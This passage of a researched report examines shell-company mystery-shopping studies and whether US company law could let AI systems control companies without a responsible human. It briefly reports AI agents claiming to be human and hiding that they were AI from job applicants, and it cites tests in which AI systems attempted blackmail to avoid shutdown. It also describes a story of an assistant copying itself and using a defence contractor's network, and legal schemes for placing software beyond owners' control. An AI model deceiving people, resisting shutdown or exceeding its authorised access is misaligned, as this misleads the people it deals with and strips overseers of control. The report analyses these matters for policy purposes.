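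The published wording fits the draft's results better. Associating the customer with terrorism changed all four outcomes, which is hard to describe as indifference. The draft's results seemed surprising partly because the researchers had asked 116 scholars of international political economy to predict them, and the scholars expected many more and much larger effects. Banks can fall far short of that forecast and still respond to risk. The change of wording matters for anyone who relies on press coverage, because the newspapers reported the drafts in 2021 and 2022. The Economist's *A new study finds that dirty money remains easy to hide* (2021), for example, concluded that the risk-based system was "broken".

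Findley and colleagues write in their summary of the article for the journal that the rules "don't work" because banks distinguished only slightly, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk customers.

### Banks and providers

Banks are large, and regulators can fine them billions of dollars. Many providers are tiny, and some countries don't supervise them at all. These differences could affect how each group reacts to a risky customer, but the researchers gave conflicting accounts of which was more sensitive to risk. In the January 2021 draft they wrote that providers were even less sensitive than banks. Two months later, in a talk abstract, Nielson (2021) described smaller firms as more sensitive. By December, ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* was reporting that they were less sensitive.

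The table suggests how both could seem true. Providers reacted to fewer versions, but three of their reactions were the kind the rules are meant to produce. They made fewer non-compliant offers when a customer demanded secrecy, came from a corrupt country or cited the identity rule, and their demands for the owner's documents did not fall noticeably. Banks reacted to more versions, but mostly by making fewer compliant offers as well as fewer non-compliant ones. In the 2010–2012 experiment, by contrast, citing the rule made no measurable difference.

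In a separate test, the researchers posed as several Russians on the Magnitsky sanctions lists and asked providers for a company. One in six of the providers that replied made a non-compliant offer, or one in 20 of all those contacted. At that rate, twenty emails would give about a 64 per cent chance of at least one such offer. Requests under sanctioned names were almost as successful as those under harmless ones. One firm explained how a ready-made company with nominees would hide the client from a bank.

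The researchers repeated this test in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, and inquiries under sanctioned names got far fewer replies. Results were similar in countries with and without Magnitsky laws, so the researchers attributed the change to the war rather than the laws. The change also shows that providers can react sharply to a customer's name when the news makes the danger obvious.

### Three explanations

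The article compares the results with three accounts of how banks make decisions. The first is expected utility, in which a bank weighs the fees a customer might bring against the chance of a fine. Such a bank should be more reluctant to deal with risky companies and more willing to deal with rich ones. Banks were slightly more reluctant to deal with risky companies, but a sixtyfold difference in turnover had no effect. The turnover result also counts against the suspicion that banks knowingly take dirty money for profit, since a bank doing so should prefer the customer with $30 million.

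The reward was weaker than it looks, though. The sums covered five years, so the richest company turned over about $6 million a year, which may not interest a large bank. The sums were also unproven claims in an email from a stranger, and a banker who disbelieved them would respond the same way as one who didn't care about money.

Behavioural economics, the study of how people depart from careful calculation, offers a second explanation. People often rely on shortcuts and overreact to vivid dangers, which would fit the stronger reactions to terrorism and secrecy. Findley and colleagues accept that some results fit this view, but say it would sometimes predict larger effects than they found.

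The researchers lean towards the third explanation, institutional routines, which they call organisational scripts. Banks write their procedures into manuals and checklists so that staff do not improvise, and many of the replies looked like templates. A clerk following a script sends every company the same list of documents, whereas the risk-based approach requires the clerk to judge the risk of each one.

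The evidence for scripts is weaker than this makes it sound, because the researchers changed their prediction. In the 2020 draft they expected scripts to make banks sensitive to a company's country, since a checklist can include a line about high-risk places. By 2021 they expected scripts to make banks insensitive to it. Both predictions are reasonable, but a theory that can predict either result gets little support from one of them. The 2020 draft's predictions about wording did hold. Reminders about rules and penalties changed little, and a demand for secrecy led to more refusals.

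The 2021 draft argued that providers, as small firms, need scripts less than banks do and so should respond more to risk. If the draft is right that they responded less, the prediction failed, and the simpler explanation is that providers face a lower risk of punishment. That is an expected-utility explanation, but it does not explain why banks were indifferent to reward. The data suggest that routine partly explains how banks behaved, but they do not settle what drives providers.

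### An invitation to apply

The article measures whether banks offered accounts and which identity documents they said they would need. A reply to a first inquiry invites the sender to apply, and much of a bank's checking happens after the application arrives. A bank could send everyone the same list of documents, then look up the country, question the owner and refuse. The researchers would see this bank as insensitive to risk. Banks, like the providers, might also list the right documents but be less strict in practice.

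The 2020 draft describes plans to open accounts at some of the banks that said yes and send money between them. The researchers also planned to have someone with a career in white-collar law enforcement visit banks and providers in seven financial centres. The email results cannot replace these tests. Of the studies in this series, only Sharman's 2009 purchases went as far as open accounts, and the five lax offers he received in the first study came from providers, not banks.

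Once an account is open, banks are supposed to monitor payments and report suspicious ones. A shell that claims to be a small consultancy and receives $20 million in a week should attract attention, but it may not. *Banks' defences against investment fraud* (FCA, 2012), a report by the British regulator, found that when banks monitored accounts, they did not use the turnover that businesses had predicted on opening them. That finding is old and covers one country, and an email experiment could not update it.

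As in Sharman's first study, a bank that looked up the owner would have found a reassuring university researcher. One bank in Singapore recognised the team and replied, "Hey, you're the Global Shell Games guys!" Banks may also treat the very rich differently, who do not usually open an account by writing to a general address.

### Two checks instead of one

Defenders of loose company formation can argue that the bank will catch what the provider misses. If a customer had only one attempt at each stage, they would be right. In the 2020–2021 repeat, about one approach in ten brought an anonymous company, and at the lower estimate one approach in 30 brought an account without the owner's identity document. The chance of succeeding at both on the first try would be

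1/10 × 1/30 = 1/300

But a customer who has the company keeps it while he looks for a bank, so the emails needed for each step are added, not multiplied. He needs about ten on average for the company and about 30 more for the account. Those 40 emails are a modest obstacle to someone with millions to hide. The total falls to 25 at the higher estimate of one in 15 for the account.

These calculations assume that banks that offered an account would have opened it once the company applied, which nobody tested. Like the Dodgy Shopping Count, they also don't account for the fact that a criminal could approach lax banks first. Bank checks still add a safeguard, because most banks ignored or refused the companies, and those that asked for the owner's passport would have created a record of the owner where the provider had none.

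A bank's identity checks help only when the company uses a careful bank. A shell formed in Wyoming can hold its account in another country, and the police then depend on that bank's files and on the foreign government's willingness to share them.

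## Can the law let an AI system control a company?

The mystery shoppers tested whether anyone records the person behind a company. Company law separately determines whether a company needs a person behind it at all. An anonymous company usually has an ordinary human owner, and a company whose owner's passport is on file can still leave every decision to an AI system.

International rules deal only with identity. The FATF defines a beneficial owner as a human being, and so assumes that every company has one. The Tax Justice Network points out that using AI to invent an identity and register a company under it is much like using a nominee, which people already do. If an AI system set up and controlled a company entirely by itself, it would be unclear whom to name as the owner.

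Owners can already let software run their companies. Lawyers disagree about whether the last owner can then leave.

### An owner who leaves the decisions to software

In the simplest arrangement, a person forms and keeps a company but lets an AI system decide what the company buys, sells and signs. The system needs no legal standing, because the company is the party to every contract. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a founder who gives AI agents instructions and then leaves them to research a market, build a prototype and write a pitch to investors. The agents are not legal persons, and Kolt notes that it may be hard to hold the founder responsible if, for example, the agents' forecasts mislead an investor. But the founder can still switch the agents off, and an investor who is harmed has someone to sue.

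Some American states' company laws allow management by software. In 2021 Wyoming extended its law on limited liability companies to decentralised autonomous organisations, which are groups that cryptocurrency users run through shared software, according to *Wyoming's DAO Statutes* (2023). A forum post, *Legal Personhood Corporate Ownership and Formation*, lists Utah and Tennessee among the states that had passed similar laws by June 2025. Tennessee lets such a company manage itself by smart contract, a program that carries out agreed rules automatically. These laws are only a partial precedent for AI control, because a smart contract applies rules that people fixed in advance, whereas an AI agent may do things its owner never considered.

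Delaware and India both require a corporation's directors to be human. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, a law review article, notes that other kinds of firm may appoint a legal person, such as another company, as manager. It proposes allowing AI managers only in private firms that are not corporations, because a corporation's mistakes can do more damage to society.

Delaware doesn't check its rule closely. LoPucki (2018) reports in *Algorithmic Entities* that he filed an annual report for a Delaware corporation without naming any director. The state took the payment and still listed the corporation as in good standing in August 2017. That was a lapse in paperwork, and a court might still refuse to treat software as a director.

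An owner who stays can rewrite the company's rules at any time and keep its profits. Bayern's *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) calls this arrangement fragile because the software can act freely only as long as the owner cooperates. The owner's power is the main safeguard for anyone who wants a human to answer for the company.

### A company without members

Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that the owner can leave altogether. He first made the case in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), starting from the observation that software can hold and spend Bitcoin without a bank. It would then need a legal form in which to own other things. He chose the American limited liability company, or LLC, because its owners, called members, can arrange its affairs almost as they please in a private contract called the operating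 agreement. His method has four steps:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement under which it will act as a particular software system determines.
3. The founder transfers to the company the equipment the system runs on and any intellectual property in the software.
4. The founder leaves, so the company has no members.

If this works, the company keeps all its legal powers, and the software decides how to use them. The company must still obey the law, and the state can still ask a court to dissolve it. The software doesn't need to be intelligent. One of Bayern's examples is a program that brokers online storage. But the software would need some way to hire a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default. The founder could put a lawyer on retainer before leaving.

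The first and third steps are uncontroversial. One possible objection to the second is that an agreement to do whatever a program decides is too vague to enforce, but Bayern replies that courts routinely enforce vaguer ones. The main dispute is over the fourth step, because many statutes dissolve an LLC that has no members left.

Bayern answers that these are mostly default rules, which apply only if the operating agreement doesn't replace them. Under the uniform LLC act, a model text on which several states have based their laws, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. This rule is not on the act's list of dissolution rules that an agreement cannot change. New York's default period is 180 days, as Bayern writes in a shorter piece, *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019). Virginia's statute suits his argument best because it lets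 people form an LLC with no members and sets no default deadline for replacing the last member to leave.

Dissolution doesn't end a company at once either. The company continues to exist while someone, not necessarily a member, sells its assets and settles its debts, which can take years. Bayern infers that software could control even a dissolved company for this limited purpose.

Legislators had ordinary reasons for allowing companies without members. Some businesses form "shelf" companies before they have a buyer, and Technical.ly gives the example of a firm whose partners have all died. In these cases the lack of members is temporary or unplanned. Bayern's argument depends on the same provisions also covering a company that will never have a member again.

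### Scherer's objections

The lawyer Matthew Scherer thinks the law does not let an AI system control a company. In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) and earlier blog posts, he argued that courts would not let an LLC continue once its only member had gone. Bayern's reply answers the objections in turn.

Scherer starts from New York's definition of an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". In his view, an organisation therefore stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. Bayern answers that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute provides for periods without members. He adds that the drafters of uniform state laws have had a rule since 1953 against putting substantive requirements into definitions.

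Scherer also argues that the uniform act requires either members or managers to run an LLC, which leaves no room for software. But the act defines a member-managed company as one that is not manager-managed. A company with neither members nor managers is therefore member-managed by definition, and Bayern concludes that the distinction does not require members or managers to run an LLC. Scherer also cites New York's statute, which refers to a manager as "him or her", as evidence that legislators had people in mind. This is his weakest argument, since companies have managed other companies in New York for decades.

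Bayern worries more about the objection that a company with no human beings in it is too strange for a court to accept, whatever the wording. He replies with an imagined case in which a robot's company buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the company and sue. A court would have to decide who had been wronged and what to do with the house, and Bayern sees no good answer to either question.

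Bayern chose an easy example, because nobody in it has lost anything. A judge would have a much better reason to look past the operating agreement if a fraud victim found no human behind the company. Bayern's textual argument is stronger, since he shows that an LLC can exist for a time without members. His claim that it can do so indefinitely depends on how courts would treat an agreement that removes the time limit. He told Cambridge University Press in *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, Author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021) that such companies "already work today", though he granted that everything in law is open to dispute.

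American courts decide questions about a company's internal affairs under the law of the state where it was formed, so Bayern needs only one state's courts to agree with him, while Scherer needs to be right in every state.

### Two companies, or a thousand members

Bayern also offers ways to avoid the fourth step. The founder could form two LLCs, make each the sole member of the other, and leave both. Each company would still have a member, but not a human one. Delaware's corporation statute stops a corporation from voting its own shares through a company it controls, but LLC statutes generally contain no such rule. PBS's *Could an artificial intelligence be considered a person under the law?* describes a version in which a different AI system controls each company. The article warns that human rights and dignity would suffer if courts upheld this arrangement.

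Alternatively, human members could stay but lose any real power. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 scattered members, each paid a small amount to join. The operating agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change, and 20 have promised in advance to vote no. Since eleven refusals would block any change, the software would keep running without interference. A simpler version has four members who all support the project and can interfere only if they agree unanimously.

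This arrangement is easier to defend in court than a company without members, because LLC statutes leave voting rules to the operating agreement and strict voting thresholds are common. A judge can still dissolve a company that can no longer carry on its business as agreed, though judges rarely do so, and a company that runs smoothly by following its software might not count as deadlocked.

### Competition for company registrations

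Bayern wrote that legislatures could easily amend their LLC statutes if they disliked the result, but LoPucki, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues that they could not. He uses "algorithmic entities" to mean companies and other legal entities with no human controllers, and he expects them to be most successful at crime. Software has no body to imprison and no fear of punishment, and a company would give it an identity to trade under.

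LoPucki's argument rests on the same competition for registrations that discourages American states from recording owners. If one jurisdiction banned software control, founders would register elsewhere, and the jurisdiction would lose revenue without preventing the practice. Existing companies could also move. LoPucki surveyed eight jurisdictions and found that only China and Japan seriously restricted a company's freedom to change the law that governs it. Even there, a company could sell its assets and send the money to a new company abroad. A ban would therefore do little until nearly every jurisdiction had adopted it.

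A government would also have to find the companies. LoPucki thinks compulsory reporting of beneficial owners would be the best method, because it would force each algorithmic entity either to disclose that software controlled it or to name a false human owner. Investigators could then question that person, and investigators report that such fronts usually confess.

He cites Sharman's first mystery-shopping study and the 2010–2012 experiment to show that neither criminals nor algorithmic entities would have much difficulty finding a willing provider. But his argument does not depend on these studies, because he says a founder can skip the provider and file directly with a government, which asks for less information. Delaware's records would show an incorporator, a registered agent and perhaps one director, none of whom needs to know who the owner is.

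Events since 2018 have given this argument mixed support. LoPucki quoted an estimate that the federal bill on ownership reporting had a 1 per cent chance of passing, yet Congress passed a version in 2021. A federal law covers every state, so states couldn't compete by offering an exemption. The Treasury, rather than any state, removed the duty for American companies in 2025. The offshore centres are a clearer counterexample, because they earn part of their income from registrations and still tightened their rules under pressure from larger states. Competition makes a ban harder to sustain, but LoPucki goes too far in calling such changes impossible.

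LoPucki and Bayern also disagree about what the software would gain. Bayern claims only basic capacities, such as owning property and making contracts. LoPucki expects an algorithmic entity to claim a company's constitutional rights as well, including the right to spend money on elections, and to use that right to campaign anonymously against its own regulation.

### A-corps

In their 2026 paper, Arbel and colleagues propose to regulate companies run by AI systems instead of banning them. They open with a story about how hard it is to work out which system did something. A man lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other firms' systems. Three months later, FBI agents tell him that his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the systems no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one made the decision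 or for whom.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identity connects an AI system's action to a responsible human, much as the know-your-customer rule connects a payment to a customer. "Thick" identity picks out a group of AI systems that share stable goals, so that a court can penalise that particular group. They think the law needs both, because even a careful owner cannot foresee or watch everything an AI agent does.

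Their solution is a new kind of legal entity called the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. AI systems would run it, but identifiable people would have to own it. Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and no contract or payment would count as the company's act without one. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited powers to other systems. Anyone who dealt with the A-corp could trace an action to the company and from there to its owners.

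Thick identity is supposed to emerge without further rules. AI systems need money and computing power to pursue any goal, and the A-corp would hold both. A manager that shared control with systems with different goals would risk losing these resources, and badly organised A-corps would run out of them and disappear. The survivors would pursue consistent goals and avoid breaking the law, since paying damages would use up resources.

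The first half of the proposal is only as reliable as the ownership records. The certificate would show which company acted, but a paid front could still be listed as its owner, as happened with the British company in the Beirut case. Nobody has tested the prediction in the second half. Fines deter an organisation that wants to keep operating, but they would not deter one that could achieve its goal with a single illegal act and had no further use for its money.

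LoPucki's warning about lax jurisdictions applies to A-corps too, since an owner could form an ordinary LLC elsewhere. Arbel and colleagues suggest that governments could require A-corp status at points that are hard to avoid, such as access to American markets or to computing power. This is a better answer than a ban in one state, but it needs new legislation and wide cooperation.

### What bans on AI personhood would reach

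The arrangements now stand as follows in American law:

| Arrangement | Human beings in the company | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Owner lets software decide | An owner with full control | Possible today |
| Voting rules make it almost impossible to overrule the software | Members with little power | Probably possible, though a court might dissolve the company |
| Two LLCs own each other | None | Disputed |
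| LLC without members | None | Possible for a limited time, disputed after that |
| Software as a director of a Delaware corporation | Shareholders | Not allowed |
| A-corp | Identified owners | Only proposed |

*Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review, discusses state laws against legal personhood for AI, including Idaho's from 2022 and Utah's from 2024. Utah's law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise personhood in AI systems, animals, plants or bodies of water. The article argues that current AI systems do not qualify for personhood, but that future ones might if they developed interests that matter morally or if recognising them benefited society.

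Neither law clearly prevents any arrangement in the table. In Bayern's scheme the legal person is the LLC, and the software only determines what the LLC does, so the software doesn't need legal personhood. Utah, for example, refuses personhood to AI systems but recognises decentralised organisations as legal entities.

A ban on AI systems holding company office would come closer to preventing such control. Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in 2025, would void any appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager and forbid AI systems to own property. The bill might still miss a memberless LLC, because the LLC would own the property and the operating agreement would not give the software an official position. An Ohio court would have to decide whether following a program's decisions amounts to appointing it as a manager. If the LLC were formed in Virginia, the court would normally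 apply Virginia law to its internal affairs.

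## What the experiments imply for AI-run companies

In the mystery-shopping studies, many providers offered a company to a client they knew only from typed messages. An AI system can write such messages, so a provider might sell a company to a system that no human is responsible for. The studies make such an offer likely, but they are much weaker evidence that the system could then pay for the company, get a tax number and trade. By December 2026, AI agents had run a few small businesses and helped to form companies. In the cases with enough detail to check, a known person or firm was behind the agent. Apparently nobody had repeated the shopping tests with an AI system as the client.

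### The argument step by step

LoPucki made an early version of the argument in 2018, when he cited the shopping studies as evidence that a company run by software could find a willing provider. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. The clients in the studies dealt with providers by email and web form.
2. AI systems can write emails and fill in web forms.
3. Some providers ask for no identity document.
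4. Such a provider could therefore offer a company to an AI system that has no responsible human, meaning a person who directs the system and has to answer for what it does.
5. A company can make contracts and hold property in its own name.
6. An AI system could therefore make contracts and hold property through a company, and nobody would answer for it.

### Could an AI system act as the client?

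The client in the email experiments only had to send a short inquiry and perhaps a follow-up message or two.

AI agents have since done harder office work than asking a provider for a price and answering a few questions. In 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, told an agent called Luna to open and run a shop. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), Luna made nearly all the decisions about design and stock, advertised for staff, interviewed at least one applicant by video call and hired two people, but failed to schedule anyone for opening day.

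An AI agent would not need to be a skilled liar to get a shell company from a provider that checks nothing. Such a provider can't tell an invented consultant, like those in the 2010–2012 experiment, from a real one, or either of them from software. AI agents have also made false claims about themselves. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes an earlier agent that ran a vending machine in the offices of the AI company Anthropic and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

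The latest evidence that some providers ask for no identification is from 2021. Some providers in the United States probably still ask for none, since federal law doesn't require incorporation services to do so. Elsewhere, the share of such providers may have risen or fallen. As providers receive more mail from machines, they may also have become warier, or they may answer less of it.

### From an offer to a working company

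The experiments recorded offers, and when Sharman did buy companies, he paid and signed as himself. An AI system would have to get through several steps that normally involve a human.

Payments can link an AI agent to a known person or company. Luna paid with its employer's corporate card, which can be traced to Andon Labs. Digital currency weakens this link because software can hold it without a bank. The Paypers' *Bank of Bots rolls out financial infrastructure for AI agents* describes a loan that an AI agent applied for, signed with its own cryptographic key and received in a digital wallet. The agent's human operator had passed the lender's identity check, so there was still a known person behind the loan.

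An AI system is not a legal person and cannot own a company, so the provider would have to record an invented name, a real person or another company as the owner. If the name were invented, the company would still appear on the register, but a court enforcing its contracts might question whether it had an owner, or might treat whoever set the system running as the owner. Lawyers already dispute whether a company can last without owners, and a company whose only owner never existed would be in a weaker position than one whose founder had left.

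In the United States, a company also needs a human to get an Employer Identification Number, the federal tax number that businesses need for most dealings with banks and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The application must name a "responsible party" who owns or controls the company. According to the National Law Review, another company could once fill this role, but the IRS now requires a natural person, who must give a taxpayer number. Under IRS guidance, nominees can't apply, and an owner who used a nominee to form the company must identify the responsible party before applying. The guidance also explains how applicants who have listed a nominee can correct the record, so the rule evidently doesn't stop every such application.

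In the bank experiment, banks offered accounts without the owner's identity document less often than providers offered anonymous companies. A company without a bank account can still own a domain name or digital currency. The experiments therefore provide stronger support for the claim that an AI system could hold assets through an anonymous company than for the claim that it could do ordinary business through one.

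### What AI agents had done by December 2026

The best-documented AI-run businesses belong to Andon Labs. Observer reports that the start-up signed a three-year lease for the San Francisco shop at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 to spend. One of its founders said the company had helped with the lease and with permits, which Luna sometimes struggled with. The staff take instructions from Luna, but Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in Stockholm, where the start-up signed the lease for a café and then gave an agent called Mona a budget and full authority over operations. These projects are good evidence that an AI system can manage a small business, with some lapses, but they are no evidence that it can do so without an owner, because Andon Labs was the legal person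 throughout.

BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a company blog post, reports that on 1 May 2026 an AI agent called Manfred filled in the IRS form, received a tax number and opened a federally insured bank account for its own company. It adds that no human signed the founding documents. The agent's developer calls the result a "zero-human company".

There are good reasons to doubt the label. The IRS form requires a natural person as the responsible party, so either the application named one or it broke the rules. Fanatical Futurist (2026), another blog, notes that American law still ties ownership and liability to people or registered entities, and that a human developer stands behind the project. According to the crypto news site Unchained, the claim that this was the first filing of its kind came from the developer's own firm. Unchained also reports a later demonstration in which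 the developer told his agents to find another legal entity and buy or sell something. An agent chose the deal, a contract for a logo, but the developer had set the goal. In May, software most likely did the paperwork for a company with a human behind it.

A financial-services firm announced on 28 May 2026, in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*, that a customer's AI agent could form a company and open its bank account in a single conversation. The firm's post *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* advises operators to form a separate company for each agent, so that an agent that goes wrong can lose no more than that company's balance. The operator still has to name a beneficial owner and pass an identity check. If many operators follow this advice, the number of companies with no staff will grow quickly, but their owners will be on file.

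As of December 2026, there is no documented case of an AI system obtaining a company without a human who wanted it to. Nor has anyone measured how providers treat an AI client, but the bank experiment could easily be adapted to do so. An AI agent could write the emails instead of research assistants, and the researchers could randomly vary whether the emails disclose that an AI wrote them.

### When the owner on file is real

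An AI system would not need a careless provider if a real person agreed to appear as the owner. A careful provider would take a certified copy of that person's passport, and the researchers would have coded its reply as compliant, even though the person on file makes no decisions for the company.

Nominees already sell this service to human clients, often through providers that do check identity. A nominee may not know who is behind the request. Luna did not tell applicants at the start of their interviews that an AI system would be their only boss, though it said no when one asked whether he would ever speak to a human. These applicants took ordinary jobs with a lawful employer, so their experience shows only that people will accept work from an AI system, sometimes before they know it is one.

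The compliance rates in the experiments therefore overstate how well the identity rule would protect against AI-run companies. They also overstate how well it protects against companies whose human owners use fronts, although the police could still question the front.

An AI system would also have little control over the nominee who legally owned its company. A human owner can sue a nominee who steals the money, if he is willing to reveal himself, but an AI system has no standing to sue. The nominee could sell the assets or switch the system off.

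### Do AI systems need companies?

A sceptic can argue that the scenario is beside the point, because current AI systems can do useful work or serious harm without a company. An agent that works for a business signs in that business's name, and attacking a computer network requires no signature. In November 2026 the State of California sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks by its AI agents, including one in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The case appears in *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), a paper on legal controls for AI agents. An anonymous company would not have helped in an attack of that kind, and the state had no trouble identifying a defendant.

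Human criminals, by contrast, regularly use shell companies. AI tools are likely to help these users first, though they save little effort on a single company because finding a willing seller was already easy. The help would matter more to someone who runs dozens of shells, each with its own filings and correspondence, but investigators would still be looking for a human being.

The sceptic is right about the present, but agents' need for companies could grow as they do more ordinary business. Kolt imagines a start-up's agents buying market data, licensing patents and suing a supplier that fails to deliver. An agent can pay for some of this from a digital wallet, but a supplier who wants an enforceable contract needs a legal person on the other side. In Kolt's example, that is the founder's company. An agent whose owner had died or lost control of it would have no such company unless it could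 still use an existing one.

An AI agent's goals can also differ from its owner's. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems, under certain conditions, attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. A system with that tendency and its own source of money would benefit from holding property that its owner could not take back. Nobody has shown a system doing this outside a test, so the reason to fix the identity rule early is to prevent a possible future abuse.

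### Which remedy closes which gap

The proposed remedies act at different points, and none covers all of them.

| Remedy | Provider that asks for nothing | Real person used as a front | Agent that trades without a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| License and inspect providers | Closes the gap where inspectors are active | Little effect | No effect |
| Verify owners for the register | Blocks invented names | Leaves a witness to question | No effect |
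| Record who controls the company | Little effect alone | Helps if somebody tests the answers | No effect |
| Tie every agent to an identified person | Helps if providers turn away unregistered agents | Little effect, since the front could register the agent too | Closes the gap if the agent's trading partners check |

Licensing company-formation providers, combined with inspections by regulators, is the remedy with the best evidence, though most of that evidence comes from offshore centres. It doesn't require a definition of AI, because a provider that insists on a certified passport copy stops an anonymous human and an unattended AI system in the same way.

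Identity checks required by the company register, as in Britain, also cover companies that founders register without a provider, but they can't show whether a verified person is a front for someone else.

Several rules already require information about who controls a company, but they are all written for human managers. The IRS definition of a responsible party, for example, includes a person who "as a practical matter, manages the applicant". An owner who leaves every decision to an AI system would truthfully enter his own name, and nothing on the form would reveal the arrangement.

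A registrar could ask whether an AI system makes the company's decisions and who can switch it off. These questions would be easy to add, but only honest owners would answer them, and an official can't tell from a form who decides what a company does. To check, inspectors would need records of how the company made its decisions.

### Tying agents to people

Some lawyers propose identifying the AI agent as well as the company. Blycha and colleagues argue that existing technical standards can show that an agent exists and had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent. Under their scheme, owners would register each AI system and link it to one or more identified legal persons. Software would then check each of the agent's actions against the legal terms that apply to it, and whoever held the authority could revoke it.

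A legal person can be a company, however. If an operator attached an agent to a shell that never recorded its owner, investigators would get no further than the shell, as happened for years in the Bangkok arms case. Arbel and colleagues' proposal avoids this problem by requiring identifiable human owners, who could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. A register of agents would need the same rule to avoid the weakness that the shopping studies exposed.

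An operator could also decline to register. Blycha and colleagues count participants who stay outside the framework as one of its limits, and Arbel and colleagues argue that voluntary adoption will not be enough. The usual proposal is for other businesses to refuse to deal with unregistered agents.

A rule that businesses may deal only with registered AI agents would copy the know-your-customer rule, which many company-formation providers ignored where nobody supervised them. Many businesses would probably ignore the new rule too if nobody supervised them, so regulators would have to send out unregistered test agents and see which businesses dealt with them.

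### Delaware's draft law

Delaware has the most developed official plan for AI-run companies. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, describe a new legal entity, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), that an AI agent would manage day to day. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and Nay runs a company that builds legal AI systems. An AIC would have a single member, who would have to give it enough capital. It would also have to keep a log of its activities and tell everyone it deals with that it is a temporary test entity.

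The plan would confine AICs to a 30-month trial, and a committee of officials, lawyers and technologists would decide which to admit. Officials could suspend an AIC and ask a court to dissolve it. According to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm's commentary dated 30 November, the bill awaits the legislature's return in January 2027.

Most of the criticism concerns liability. The member would not owe the AIC's debts unless it failed to fund the company properly or used it to commit fraud or wilfully break the law. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, expects "an overly generous liability shield", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. Frank Burns, a Delaware legislator, says in Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) that the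 shield would encourage people to use riskier models and that the state wanted more income from company registrations. In October, the chair of the House of Representatives' oversight committee asked the governor for all documents on the plan. Patibanda-Sanchez denies that the aim is to shield anyone, and says in WHYY's *Not putting brakes on* that the state wants to define where liability falls.

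The draft does more for identification than ordinary American company law, because officials would know which companies AI agents run and could read their logs. But the member may itself be a company, and Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez do not say whether it would then have to name the person behind it. Delaware's ordinary records would not show the name. The admission committee could fix this by asking for a verified human owner.

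Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez also warn that without a lawful American form, AI commerce will move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. They may be right about digital-currency networks, which the experiments did not cover. For company formation, the experiments suggest the opposite, since offshore providers asked for identification more often than American ones. The trial would also be optional, so an operator who wanted to stay anonymous could have an ordinary American company form the contracts instead.
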